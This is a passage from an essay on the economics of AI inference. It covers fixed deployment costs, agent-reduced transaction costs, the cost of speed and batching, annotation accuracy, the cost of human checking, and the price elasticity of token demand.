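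One of their examples is an online shop that keeps getting better at predicting what customers want. At first it only recommends products. Once its predictions are accurate enough, it can profitably post goods before anyone orders them and collect the ones people don't want. This would be a different business, with its own vans and returns system. But the shop can make this change because its predictions become more accurate, not because they become cheaper. If each wrong parcel costs $5 to collect, cutting the cost of a prediction from a cent to a hundredth of a cent hardly matters.

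Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a related effect within a company. In their model, work is a series of steps, and AI can carry out several neighbouring steps in an unbroken chain. Suppose AI is good at four of the five steps in handling an insurance claim but slightly worse than a clerk at the middle one. If handing the claim to the clerk and back takes time, it may be cheaper to let the AI do all five. Gains can come in jumps, because a small improvement in the AI at the middle step may be enough to remove two handovers and change the whole job.

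### Fixed costs and the lesson of computer vision

Companies could already automate one kind of fuzzy task, visual work, cheaply before language models became widely available. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) asked why so few businesses would find this worthwhile. From a US government database of occupations, they identified 420 tasks that computer vision might do, such as checking products for defects, and asked people who knew the work how accurate a system would have to be. They compared the cost of building and running such a system over five years with the cost of paying people to do the same task.

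One example is a small bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking that ingredients have not spoiled makes up about 6% of their duties, so a camera that did it could save roughly $14,000 a year. Svanberg and colleagues estimate that a vision system would cost $1,765,000 to engineer and $242,840 a year to maintain. With future payments discounted at 5% a year, as in the study, the total is nearly $2.9 million over five years, excluding data and computing. The savings over the same period would be about $65,000.

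Svanberg and colleagues found that only 23% of the pay for vision tasks across the economy went to tasks worth automating firm by firm. Doubling the value of the systems raised this only to 30%. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* reports that 80% of vision tasks are technically feasible to automate and attributes the gap to "last mile" costs, the expense of adapting a general system to each business.

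The fixed cost, F, kept companies from using vision systems. The cost per use, c, was already very low. On the study's figures, an hour of computing cost $0.34 and could in principle process 50 million images, which is less than a millionth of a cent per image. Free inference would have changed almost none of the results.

General models matter here mainly because they lower F, as Matt Webb found with the radio programme pages. A business still has to test the system, connect it to its records and keep it working. In a further scenario, Svanberg and colleagues assumed free data, free computing and only a small engineering team, at $165,000 to set up and $122,840 a year to maintain. This is roughly the situation of a company that finds an existing model good enough for its task. The share of pay worth automating rose to 49%, but the bakery would still have lost money.

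The other way to reduce the problem is to spread the fixed cost over more users. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) extended the earlier study by letting companies automate part of a task as well as all of it. If each company had to build its own system, automation would be worthwhile for work that accounts for 10.8% of the pay for vision tasks, and more than 99.99% of companies would automate nothing. That share of pay would be 96.7% if all the companies in an industry group shared one system, and 99.6% with a single system for the whole economy.

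The economy-wide figure is an upper bound, and the industry figure may also be too high if each customer needs its own last-mile work. All of these figures are shares of a small total, and even the highest amounts to less than 4% of US pay.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation will often be the cheapest option in the long run, because the last few points of accuracy cost far more than the first. They estimate that a small system could replace 80% of the labour of sorting images into two categories, but only 35% with 500 categories. But in their results, this conclusion depends heavily on scale. Most of the worthwhile automation is partial when companies build separately, whereas work accounting for 95.8% of the pay is worth automating completely when the whole economy shares one system. A general language model is already shared about as widely as any software can be, so it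 may be closer to the shared system, at least for tasks that need little customisation.

Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *AI and Scale*. In their model, the scale of a task explains about 63% of the variation across tasks in AI's advantage over people. They project that, as computing gets cheaper, 23% of firms, employing 60% of workers, will use computer vision to automate work by 2035.

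All three studies measure the benefit of automation by the wages it saves, so they leave out tasks that nobody was paid to do. Venkatesh Rao's notes on a box of cheap electronic parts, for example, would have a value of zero in these models. The studies show how fixed costs block the automation of existing work, but they can't show how many new products become viable when those costs fall.

### The cost of making a deal

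Some products don't exist because arranging the sale takes more time and effort than it's worth to the buyer and seller. Suppose someone would pay $15 to borrow a tile cutter for an afternoon, and a stranger two streets away would lend one for $5. If finding each other, agreeing on terms and arranging the handover takes each of them half an hour, they probably won't bother.

Economists call these transaction costs. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that they help explain why companies exist, since it can be cheaper to employ people than to negotiate a new contract for every piece of work. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents, programs that search, negotiate and buy on someone's behalf, could greatly reduce these costs. Much of the work consists of fuzzy tasks such as reading listings, comparing quotes and writing messages. An agent can approach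 many sellers at once and keep negotiating for months, because it costs almost nothing to run.

They expect agents to replace some human intermediaries, but think it may matter more that people attempt things they would not otherwise have tried. Agents could also make better market designs practical. In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a way to match two groups, such as workers and employers, so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. The method requires everyone to rank their options, which is unrealistic with thousands of jobs. An agent might work out a ranking from a conversation about what the person wants.

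Cheap agents could also make a market worse. If a tailored job application takes an hour to write, people apply only for jobs they want, and employers can treat the effort as a sign of interest. If an agent can write one for a cent, an applicant may as well apply for everything. Employers then have to read many more applications and learn less about the applicant from each one. Each applicant's decision is sensible, but together these decisions reduce the value of applying. In terms of the entry condition, v falls as N rises.

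Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by making some actions expensive again, for example by charging people to post. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, already lets sites charge automated visitors for each page they read. Such charges would offset part of the saving.

Consumers won't necessarily get the savings. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between shops by making search easy, but large differences remain. Sellers may make their prices harder to compare to confuse agents. A shop that supplies the agent may have it favour the shop's own products. Agents also have to know what their users want. This is easier when the user is selling a house, and mainly cares about price and speed, than when the user is buying one. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, leave the overall effect on welfare open.

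### Why faster answers cost more

The entry condition uses a single cost, c, but the cost of the same answer from the same model can vary widely with how soon the customer needs it.

To produce a token, a chip has to read from memory all the weights the model uses for that token. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can read 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading 10 gigabytes of weights takes about 3 milliseconds. This limits one user to about 335 tokens a second. If each weight is two bytes, the arithmetic takes only about a hundredth of a millisecond, so the parts of the chip that do it are idle nearly all the time.

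Actual speeds are somewhat lower. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) tested a small model with 2.96 gigabytes of weights on a graphics card that reads 936 gigabytes a second. The card takes about 3.2 milliseconds to read the weights, which limits it to about 316 items a second. The measured peak was 200 items a second, or 63% of the limit.

Operators reduce the waste by batching, which means processing several users' requests together so that they share each reading of the weights. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, with a single chip and short texts:

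time per token = the larger of (size of weights ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × number of weights × batch size ÷ arithmetic speed)

For the 10-gigabyte example, with the chip rented at $2 an hour and able to do 10¹⁵ operations a second, the formula gives these results:

| Requests in the batch | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user | Chip cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 ms | 335 | $1.66 |
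| 30 | 3 ms | 335 | $0.055 |
| 300 | 3 ms | 333 | $0.0056 |
| 600 | 6 ms | 167 | $0.0056 |

Adding another user to a batch costs almost nothing until the batch reaches about 300 requests. Beyond that, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and a larger batch makes everyone wait longer without saving money.

In practice, batching adds delay well before that point. Unless a service is very busy, the operator has to hold early requests until enough others arrive. For every new token, the chip also has to read a record of that user's text, and users can't share this reading. Erdil calculates that Mistral Large 2, a large open-weight model, requires 36 gigabytes of it per output token when the text is 100,000 tokens long. At $2 an hour per chip, that reading alone costs about $6 per million tokens, however large the batch.

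Large models also need several chips, which have to exchange partial results several times within each layer. Bigger batches mean more data to exchange. Adding chips leaves each one with fewer weights to read but increases the time spent communicating, so beyond a certain number, more chips make the model slower. Erdil finds that this communication delay is the main limit for short texts at scale, rather than memory bandwidth. Doubling memory bandwidth would cut the time per token by only about 20%.

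Erdil's estimates for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, show how expensive it can be to run a model at its maximum speed. An efficient setup with eight H100 chips and 58 requests in a batch gives each user 61 tokens a second at $1.31 per million tokens. The fastest possible setup uses 48 chips and reaches 122 tokens a second. If it served one user at a time, it would cost about $219 per million tokens, or 167 times as much for twice the speed. An operator that accepted a slightly lower speed could share those chips among several users and charge far less.

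Software can improve the trade-off between speed and cost. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. The method preserves the large model's output probabilities, so quality doesn't drop. Erdil estimates that if each predicted token has an 80% chance of being accepted, the method roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B and raises the cost per token by about 12%. jyn reports that software for serving live users is gaining efficiency faster than software for offline batches, which should narrow the cost gap between them.

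Customers seem to value speed highly. Erdil assumed that the price they would pay for a token rises as a power of its speed, and found that an exponent of about 3 best fit the speeds and prices offered in 2024. By that estimate, customers would pay about eight times as much per token for twice the speed.

Paying eight times as much for inference that is twice as fast can save money when a worker is waiting for the output. Suppose the worker costs $30 an hour and waits for 1,000 tokens, generated at 100 tokens a second and priced at $5 per million. The tokens cost half a cent, while the ten seconds of waiting cost about eight cents. The faster service would add 3.5 cents to the bill and save about 4 cents of the worker's time.

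### Products that need an answer in time

For some products, an answer has no value if it comes too late. A translated sentence is not much help once the conversation has moved on. A price cut can't make such a product viable until the model is fast enough, and the longest acceptable delay depends on the kind of product.

In live conversation, an AI needs to start replying quickly more than it needs to generate text quickly. People speak at around 10,000 words an hour, according to Appenzeller, or about four tokens a second, and even a slow service can produce text faster than that. But people in conversation usually leave only about a fifth of a second between turns, so a pause of two or three seconds feels awkward. Sending a message to a distant server and back can take a tenth of a second, and the software also needs time to recognise the speech and produce a spoken reply.

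The length of pause a designer allows limits how much a voice assistant can reason before it speaks. If the limit is half a second and the other steps take 0.2 seconds, the model has 0.3 seconds left. At 100 tokens a second, it can write 30 tokens of intermediate steps, which is barely a sentence. At 1,000 tokens a second, it can write 300, perhaps enough to check a date or notice that the customer has already explained the problem. When a product must respond within a set time, faster inference can therefore improve its answers as well as its response time.

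Delays also add up when a program calls a model repeatedly and each call depends on the one before. An agent that needs 40 calls to book a trip takes two minutes if each call takes three seconds, and 12 seconds if each takes 0.3. A traveller might wait 12 seconds at the screen, but would probably do something else during two minutes. The designer of the slower agent therefore has to build a different product, one that works in the background and sends a message when it finishes. Running many agents at once doesn't shorten this wait, because no call can start until the previous one ends.

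## How well do models do fuzzy tasks at scale, and what does checking cost?

Recent language models label short texts about as consistently as careful people do, often for less than a tenth of a cent each. But their accuracy varies a lot from task to task, and paying people to find their mistakes can easily cost more than the inference.

### Sorting texts into categories

Much of the evidence comes from social scientists, who used to pay people to label thousands of texts. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) used 6,183 tweets and news articles to compare ChatGPT with crowd workers, people who do small online jobs for a few cents each. The tasks included judging whether a text was relevant to a topic and what position it took. ChatGPT received instructions but no labelled examples, and on average it was about 25 percentage points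 more accurate than the crowd workers. Each ChatGPT label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk.

That price now looks high. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) tested 59 models on sorting 1,000 short posts about academic research into categories such as praise, critique and sarcasm. The best low-cost models matched 97% to 99% of the reference labels, and several could label 50,000 posts for a few dollars, or roughly a hundredth of a cent each. But AI models wrote the posts, and Haman assigned a reference label only when three leading models agreed. This removed most of the posts that a model might reasonably get wrong, so the scores mainly measure how well low-cost models label clear cases. Some small models failed even on these. Llama 3.2 3B, which can run on an ordinary laptop, got only 4% of the difficult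 sarcastic posts right.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested models on 18 harder tasks, with texts and labels from published research. Their main measure, macro-F1, penalises both false alarms and missed cases, and gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. The best general model scored 92.5 out of 100 at identifying types of figurative language and 83.9 at spotting misinformation. The best score for rating empathy in peer-support conversations was 31.4, below the 33.3 expected from random guessing.

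More expensive models did not reliably produce better labels. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest median score, 66.9, and cost $0.86 per thousand items. Claude Fable 5.1 had a median of 65.3 and cost $7.90 per thousand, while the open-weight Gemma 4 31B scored 61.1 and cost $0.055. RoBERTa-large beat all the general models on 9 of the 17 tasks with a published comparison. It is a much smaller and older model that researchers had trained on labelled examples of each task. RoBERTa scored 71.6 on empathy, so that task can be learned. The general models probably lacked the human labellers' conventions, which a paragraph of instructions may not convey.

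These scores treat the human label as correct, but people disagree with each other. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three PhD students label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same written instructions. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, they averaged 0.61 with each other, and the models ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 with them, apart from one old model that did worse. On the other seven tasks, the students averaged 0.28 and the same models ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. The 165 crowd workers, as a group, agreed with the students less than the models did.

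People and models also struggled with the same texts. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched the third student's label about 89% of the time when the other two students agreed with each other, and 66% of the time when they disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote the instructions for one task, with clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached a similar level, although two small models got worse. A retailer that wants its email sorted more consistently may gain more from defining its categories clearly than from paying for a better model.

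The three students were the paper's authors, and they had no training or discussion before they started. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more often, so the result does not show that models match a trained team.

### Running a model over every row

Besides labelling data in bulk, a company may want to extract dates from contracts, match customer records from two databases, or summarise a year of complaints. Database researchers have built systems that do such jobs with "semantic operators", commands whose conditions are written in plain language. An ordinary database command might select every order above $100. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) describes, as an example, a semantic operator that selects tweets about a product and another that labels each tweet's sentiment.

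LOTUS, a system described in *Semantic Operators* (2024), defines each operator by a thorough and expensive "gold" method. The model filters a table by reading every row separately, matches two tables by considering every possible pair of rows, and finds the best few items by comparing them two at a time. It summarises a large collection by summarising small groups of texts, then groups of those summaries, until only one summary is left.

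Matching gets expensive faster than other fuzzy tasks. Comparing 10,000 supplier names with another 10,000 takes 100 million calls, which would cost $10,000 at a hundredth of a cent each. If a cheap similarity score first picks the 20 most likely matches for each name, the model has to judge only 200,000 pairs, for $20. But this method misses any true match that the score leaves out.

LOTUS similarly filters rows using scores that take little compute to produce. A small model or a numerical measure of similarity scores every row, and the system accepts the highest-scoring rows and rejects the lowest. The large model processes only the rows in between. The user sets an accuracy target and an acceptable risk of missing it. On a fact-checking benchmark, with a target of 90% and an accepted risk of 20%, the optimised program ran 1.7 times faster than the gold version and kept 99.8% of the gold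 version's accuracy. On a biomedical classification task, where the gold method needed far more calls, LOTUS was up to 1,000 times faster.

The accuracy guarantee covers only agreement with the gold method, which here is the large model. If that model misreads sarcasm, an optimised program that agrees with it 99% of the time will misread nearly all the same texts.

Palimpzest, the system described in *A Declarative System for Optimizing AI Workloads* (2024), chooses among whole plans, which can use different models and methods for each step. On tasks in legal discovery, property search and matching medical data formats, one plan was 2.9 times cheaper and 3.3 times faster than the baseline, with better results. Another was 9.1 times cheaper than running GPT-4 on one item at a time, but its F1 score was 83.5% of GPT-4's. That plan is worth using only if the extra mistakes cost less than it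 saves.

Operators can also put several rows in one call and send the instructions only once, as *Factorized and Vectorized Execution* (2026) describes. With 500 tokens of instructions and 50 tokens per text, labelling 20 texts separately takes 11,000 input tokens, while labelling them together takes 1,500. That is an 86% saving, close to the figure in the title of *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026). LOTUS's gold filter does not combine rows in this way, because models can lose accuracy on long inputs. Haman also cites evidence that batching and the order of items can affect cheap models more than strong ones.

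The accuracy figures for labels are little help in judging summaries and translations, which can be good in many different ways. Both also take longer to check than labels. Finding out what a summary left out means reading the original, and someone checking a translation needs to know both languages and read both texts. Checking can take a large part of the time it would have taken to do the job by hand.

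### Reading ten thousand papers

Benjamin Dichter's project at CatalystNeuro shows what cheap inference over a large collection of papers can make possible. His team wanted to measure how often later papers reuse the neuroscience data that researchers have made public in the DANDI Archive. A search can find candidate papers, but a paper may mention a dataset without using it. The team therefore needed a model to read about ten thousand candidates and decide whether each one had reused the data.

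In August 2025, no model on sale had the capability the team used. By March 2026 one did, but a full pass would have cost several thousand dollars, so Dichter thought the team could analyze only a sample. By August the price was about a cent a paper, which made it practical to cover every paper.

A random sample would have been enough to estimate how common data reuse is. If 3% of the papers reused data, a sample of 500 would contain about 15 of them, and the team could estimate the overall rate as roughly 2% to 5%. But most datasets would not appear in the sample's results, so the team would have to go through every paper, and list the reuse they found, to be able to tell a dataset's owner who has used it.

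Large organisations could do this kind of work before inference became cheap enough for a small company to do it. Google DeepMind (2024) described using its Gemini model to find the relevant papers in a collection of 200,000 and extract data from them within a day.

### Why rare cases are expensive to check

Human checking would raise Dichter's bill of a little over $100 by an amount that depends on the model's error rate and how rare the target items are.

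Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 10,000 papers reuse the data, and that the model flags 95% of those papers (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 97% of the others unflagged (its specificity). It then flags 285 of the 300 and misses 15. It also flags 3% of the other 9,700 papers, which is 291 false alarms.

The model judges 97% of the papers correctly, but half of its 576 flags are wrong. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, checking them all takes 96 hours. At $40 an hour, that costs $3,840, compared with about $100 for the inference.

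The same error rates give very different results when true cases are rarer or more common:

| Papers that reuse data, out of 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct | Hours to check every flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 29 | 299 | 9% | 55 |
| 300 | 285 | 291 | 49% | 96 |
| 3,000 | 2,850 | 210 | 93% | 510 |

A benchmark with equal numbers of true and false cases would not reveal this problem, because a model with these error rates would score 96% on it, and about 97% of its flags would be right.

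A further tenfold fall in the price of inference would save this project $90. Raising the specificity from 97% to 99% would cut the false alarms from 291 to 97 and save 32 hours of checking, worth about $1,290. The team would therefore spend less overall with the more accurate model, even if it cost ten times as much to run.

Reading all 10,000 papers by hand at ten minutes each would take 1,667 hours. Using the model and checking its flags still removes 94% of that human work. Nearly all the remaining work is checking, which cheaper inference doesn't reduce.

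*LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) reports a real case with a similar pattern, in which the task was to score transcripts of people telling stories. Three large models annotated 64 transcripts in 10 to 30 minutes, and the most expensive cost ¥0.66, or about nine US cents. Their chance-corrected agreement with human scorers ranged from 0.73 to 0.79, compared with 0.87 between the humans. People then spent 21 hours checking the output at about three minutes a file, which implies about 420 files. The whole process took 24 hours, seven-eighths of which was human checking, compared with an estimated 69 hours by hand.

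### Putting a price on mistakes

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, offer a way to decide how much accuracy is worth buying. They express everything that matters about an answer in dollars:

average cost per query = inference cost + (price of delay × delay) + (price of an error × error rate) + (price of abstaining × abstention rate)

The price of an error is the most a user would pay to avoid one mistake. Abstaining also has a price. A model abstains when it declines to answer, for example by passing a question to a person.

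In the example of the 10,000 papers, each false alarm takes ten minutes of someone's time, which costs $6.67. On average, false alarms cost 19 cents per paper, while inference costs one cent.

The formula also gives a break-even point between two models. If delay doesn't matter, the more accurate model is worth buying when:

price of an error > extra inference cost ÷ reduction in error rate

Zellinger and Thomson applied this to difficult questions from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Three ordinary models got 22% to 31% of the questions wrong. Three reasoning models got 3% to 6% wrong but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question. The break-even price of an error is $0.01 in the paper's abstract but $0.14 to $0.20 in its detailed results. Even $0.20 is small, since a mistake that makes someone spend five minutes redoing the task costs more than that at any wage above $2.40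 an hour.

Delay can affect which model is the better choice. When a minute of waiting cost $5, the slower reasoning models were generally worth using only if a mistake cost more than about $10.

They conclude that businesses automating meaningful human work should usually choose the most capable model, because mistakes will cost far more than inference. This is a serious objection to the idea that cheapness matters most, but the evidence comes from mathematics, where the reasoning models removed most of the errors. In Ibrahim and Zaki's labelling tasks, the most expensive model was not the most accurate. Moving from Gemma 4 31B to Gemini 3.8 Flash did raise median accuracy from 62.6% to 67.8%, for an extra $0.0008 per item. By the formula above, that is worth paying if a wrong label costs more than about 1.5 cents, and both models cost less than a tenth of a cent per item. A buyer should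 therefore test models on its own task and pay for the accuracy it measures there.

The cost of an error can be hard to estimate. For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson start with malpractice claims, which pay out about $500,000 on average. They estimate that one diagnosis in 100,000 leads to a claim, that two-thirds of claims involve a genuine error, and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. About one error in 1,500 therefore leads to a payout, which makes the average error cost $333. This figure counts only what the doctor's side pays and leaves out the patient's loss of health unless there is a lawsuit, so the cost to society is probably much higher.

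A misfiled episode on Matt Webb's site for browsing radio programmes does almost no harm. Cheap models are best suited to tasks like this, because nobody needs to check the results.

### Cheaper ways to check

To make each check faster, the model could return the sentence that led it to flag a paper, and an ordinary program could confirm that the sentence appears there. If each check then took one minute instead of ten, checking 576 flags would take under ten hours. However, a genuine sentence may not prove that the paper reused the data, and this method would not find the 15 papers the model missed.

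Missed papers are hard to find because they are scattered among 9,424 unflagged ones. A team could audit a random sample, but reading 300 papers would take 50 hours and most likely turn up none that were missed. Finding none would show only that the total number missed was probably below about 94.

Somebody who wants a count and doesn't need a list can correct the model's total statistically:

true share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

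In the example, this gives (0.0576 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03, the true figure. But the team has to estimate the model's error rates from papers that people have labelled. If the team estimated the specificity at 96% instead of 97%, the corrected count would be 193 instead of 300.

Estimating the specificity to within a percentage point would take more than 1,100 labelled papers, or over 180 hours of reading. For 10,000 papers, checking every flag is quicker. For a million similar papers, checking every flag would take 9,600 hours, while the sample would be no larger. Auditing a sample therefore saves time on large jobs, but it cannot replace checking each flag when every result matters to somebody, as when a flag leads to a rejected insurance claim.

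Correction becomes harder when a model makes more mistakes about some groups than others. If older papers cite datasets less formally, for instance, a model might miss more reuse in them, and the results would show a rise in reuse that never happened. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often labelling errors lead researchers to wrong conclusions. They used 18 models to produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks from published studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for about half.

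Those models are now old, and the mistakes were most common where an effect was close to the threshold of statistical significance. But better models may not remove the problem, since Baumann and colleagues found that a model's accuracy explained little of the variation in risk. Methods that combine many model labels with a few human ones reduced false discoveries to the intended rate, but they raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone gave about 10% false discoveries, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction.

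### Using models to find the doubtful cases

People can save time by checking only the answers a model is unsure about, provided its confidence scores are well calibrated. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Ibrahim and Zaki tested Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a probability for each category, writes no text, and cost under three cents per thousand items. They kept Jev's label when it was confident and sent the remaining items to a larger model. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the larger model, the combination cost 56% as much as Gemini alone and reached a median accuracy of 67.4%, compared with Gemini's 67.8%.

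On the empathy task, though, Jev reported at least 90% confidence for 78% of the items and was right about only 38% of those. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore recommend labelling a small sample by hand for every new task before relying on the confidence scores.

Sending doubtful items to a stronger model also helps less if the stronger model makes the same mistakes as the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared Jev with large language models at grading work against a written marking scheme. The larger models repeated nearly all the errors Jev made confidently, and combining the two kinds of model brought only small gains.

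Repeated runs of one model can make the same mistakes. If each run had an independent 70% chance of being right, a majority vote of nine runs would be right about 90% of the time. But if the model gets the same 70% of items right every time and the other 30% wrong, the vote will still be right 70% of the time and cost nine times as much as a single run. Real models are somewhere in between. Zellinger and Thomson point out that asking the same question again does not reliably produce a correct answer.

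Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much extra information comes from asking several different models. Each "judge" had to choose the better of two responses. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the number of fully independent judges that would give the same amount of information is:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten judges, made by giving five small open-weight models two sets of instructions each, had an average correlation of 0.21, so they gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so they gave only as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one of them alone. Adding weaker models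 increased the independent information but did not make the majority vote more accurate.

A model that checks another model's work can also give a misleading error rate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. It also understates the accuracy of stronger models. Haman cites a 2024 theoretical result by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no statistical correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

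Disagreement between models is still useful for deciding which texts people should read first. Nakamura and colleagues found that disagreement among their 13 models was about three times as high on texts that had divided the students as on texts where the students were unanimous. A reviewer with time for 50 texts will learn more from texts the models disagree on than from a random 50. But the reviewer should keep some of that time for a random sample, because mistakes that all the models share don't show up as disagreement.

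### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

If AI speeds up one stage of a project, the slower stages can become the bottleneck. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists about their use of AI. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

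Scientists who save time with AI spend some of it checking the output. According to Codreanu's figures, which Hall quotes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 89% of them spend more than a tenth of the time saved on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Checking still leaves the other 54% with at least three-quarters of the time they saved.

These are the scientists' own estimates. The survey recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, and two of the three organisations behind it develop AI models. OpenAI's own study, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), used records of what scientists did, analysing more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more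 often when a request needed more expertise. This leaves out any checking they did outside the chat, such as rerunning an analysis or looking up a reference.

The cost of checking also differs widely between fields. Codreanu contrasts a mathematical proof, which can be checked against formal rules, with a prediction of a protein's function, which somebody has to test in a living system. A computer can check a formally written proof cheaply. In the protein case, cheaper inference mainly produces more predictions for the same laboratory to test.

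## Has cheaper inference led to more use and to new products?

AI use has grown enormously as inference has become cheaper. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, about 330 times as many. Zhang and colleagues found that weekly volume on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026.

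Lower prices are only one possible cause of the growth in use. Over the same period, models became more capable, more people learned to use them, and developers built agents that use far more tokens on each task. Using more tokens also doesn't necessarily mean new products, because a company can use ten times as many tokens to do what it did before.

### How spending responds to price

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity stays constant, total spending changes as follows:

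new spending ÷ old spending = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − elasticity)

A tenfold price cut then has these effects:

| Elasticity | Tokens bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.3 times as many | falls to 63% |
| 1 | 10 times as many | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 16 times as many | rises 1.6 times |
| 2 | 100 times as many | rises 10 times |

Many people in the AI industry expect an elasticity above 1, meaning that total spending on inference rises as its price falls. They call this the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient. Jevons was writing about the amount of coal used, but people who apply his idea to AI often mean the amount of money spent.

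The two versions coincide if tokens get cheaper because each one needs less computing. With an elasticity of 1.2, a tenfold gain in efficiency leads buyers to use 16 times as many tokens, each needing a tenth of the computing, so both computing and spending rise 1.6 times. But if the price falls because sellers accept smaller profits, buyers use more computing whenever the elasticity is above zero, even if they spend less.

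Elasticity is hard to estimate from sales figures. Better models tend to cost more and sell more, so comparing models can make buyers look indifferent to price. Comparisons over time have the opposite bias, because interest in AI has grown while prices have fallen, and in a simple comparison all the growth in sales is attributed to lower prices.

### The same model from different hosts

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tried to avoid both problems by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. The hosts run the same model but often charge very different prices for it. Demirer and colleagues collected daily prices and token counts from OpenRouter and fitted this equation:

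log(tokens) = β₁ log(price) + β₂ log(output speed) + β₃ log(delay before first token) + β₄ log(maximum text length) + fixed effects + error

The elasticity is β₁ without its minus sign. Fixed effects are constants that absorb differences unrelated to price. In the strictest version, each model has its own constant for each day, so a burst of interest in one model isn't mistaken for a response to its price. Each host also has a constant for each model, because some hosts are always more popular. The estimate then depends on whether a host sells more than usual relative to its rivals that day when its relative price is lower than usual.

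The estimated elasticity was 0.55 with constants only for the date, 1.08 with a constant for each model added, and 1.11 in the strictest version. The last estimate has a standard error of 0.22, which implies a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the data don't establish whether even this elasticity is above 1.

The elasticity for the whole market is probably lower. When one host cuts its price, some of its extra customers come from other hosts, which wouldn't happen if every host made the same cut. OpenRouter also sends many requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the measured response may not reflect customers' choices. Demirer and colleagues conclude that lower prices are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run.

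They don't show what happens over longer periods. A company may need months to decide whether to use a language model, so a price change won't affect that decision by the next day. A response of 1.11 is weak for customers choosing between copies of the same model, which suggests that many of them don't compare prices daily. These customers might still start a new project after a year of falling prices.

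### Use and spending in 2026

Prices fell much further in 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports OpenRouter figures showing that paid token use rose 44-fold between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, while the average price per token fell 83% and spending rose 7.6-fold. OpenRouter's measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth quarter up to 16 November. In the latest four-week comparison, token use rose 39% and spending growth rounded to zero.

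The figure of 5.5 can't be a stable elasticity, because by the formula above a tenfold price cut would then raise spending more than 30,000-fold. More plausibly, demand was growing quickly for other reasons while prices fell.

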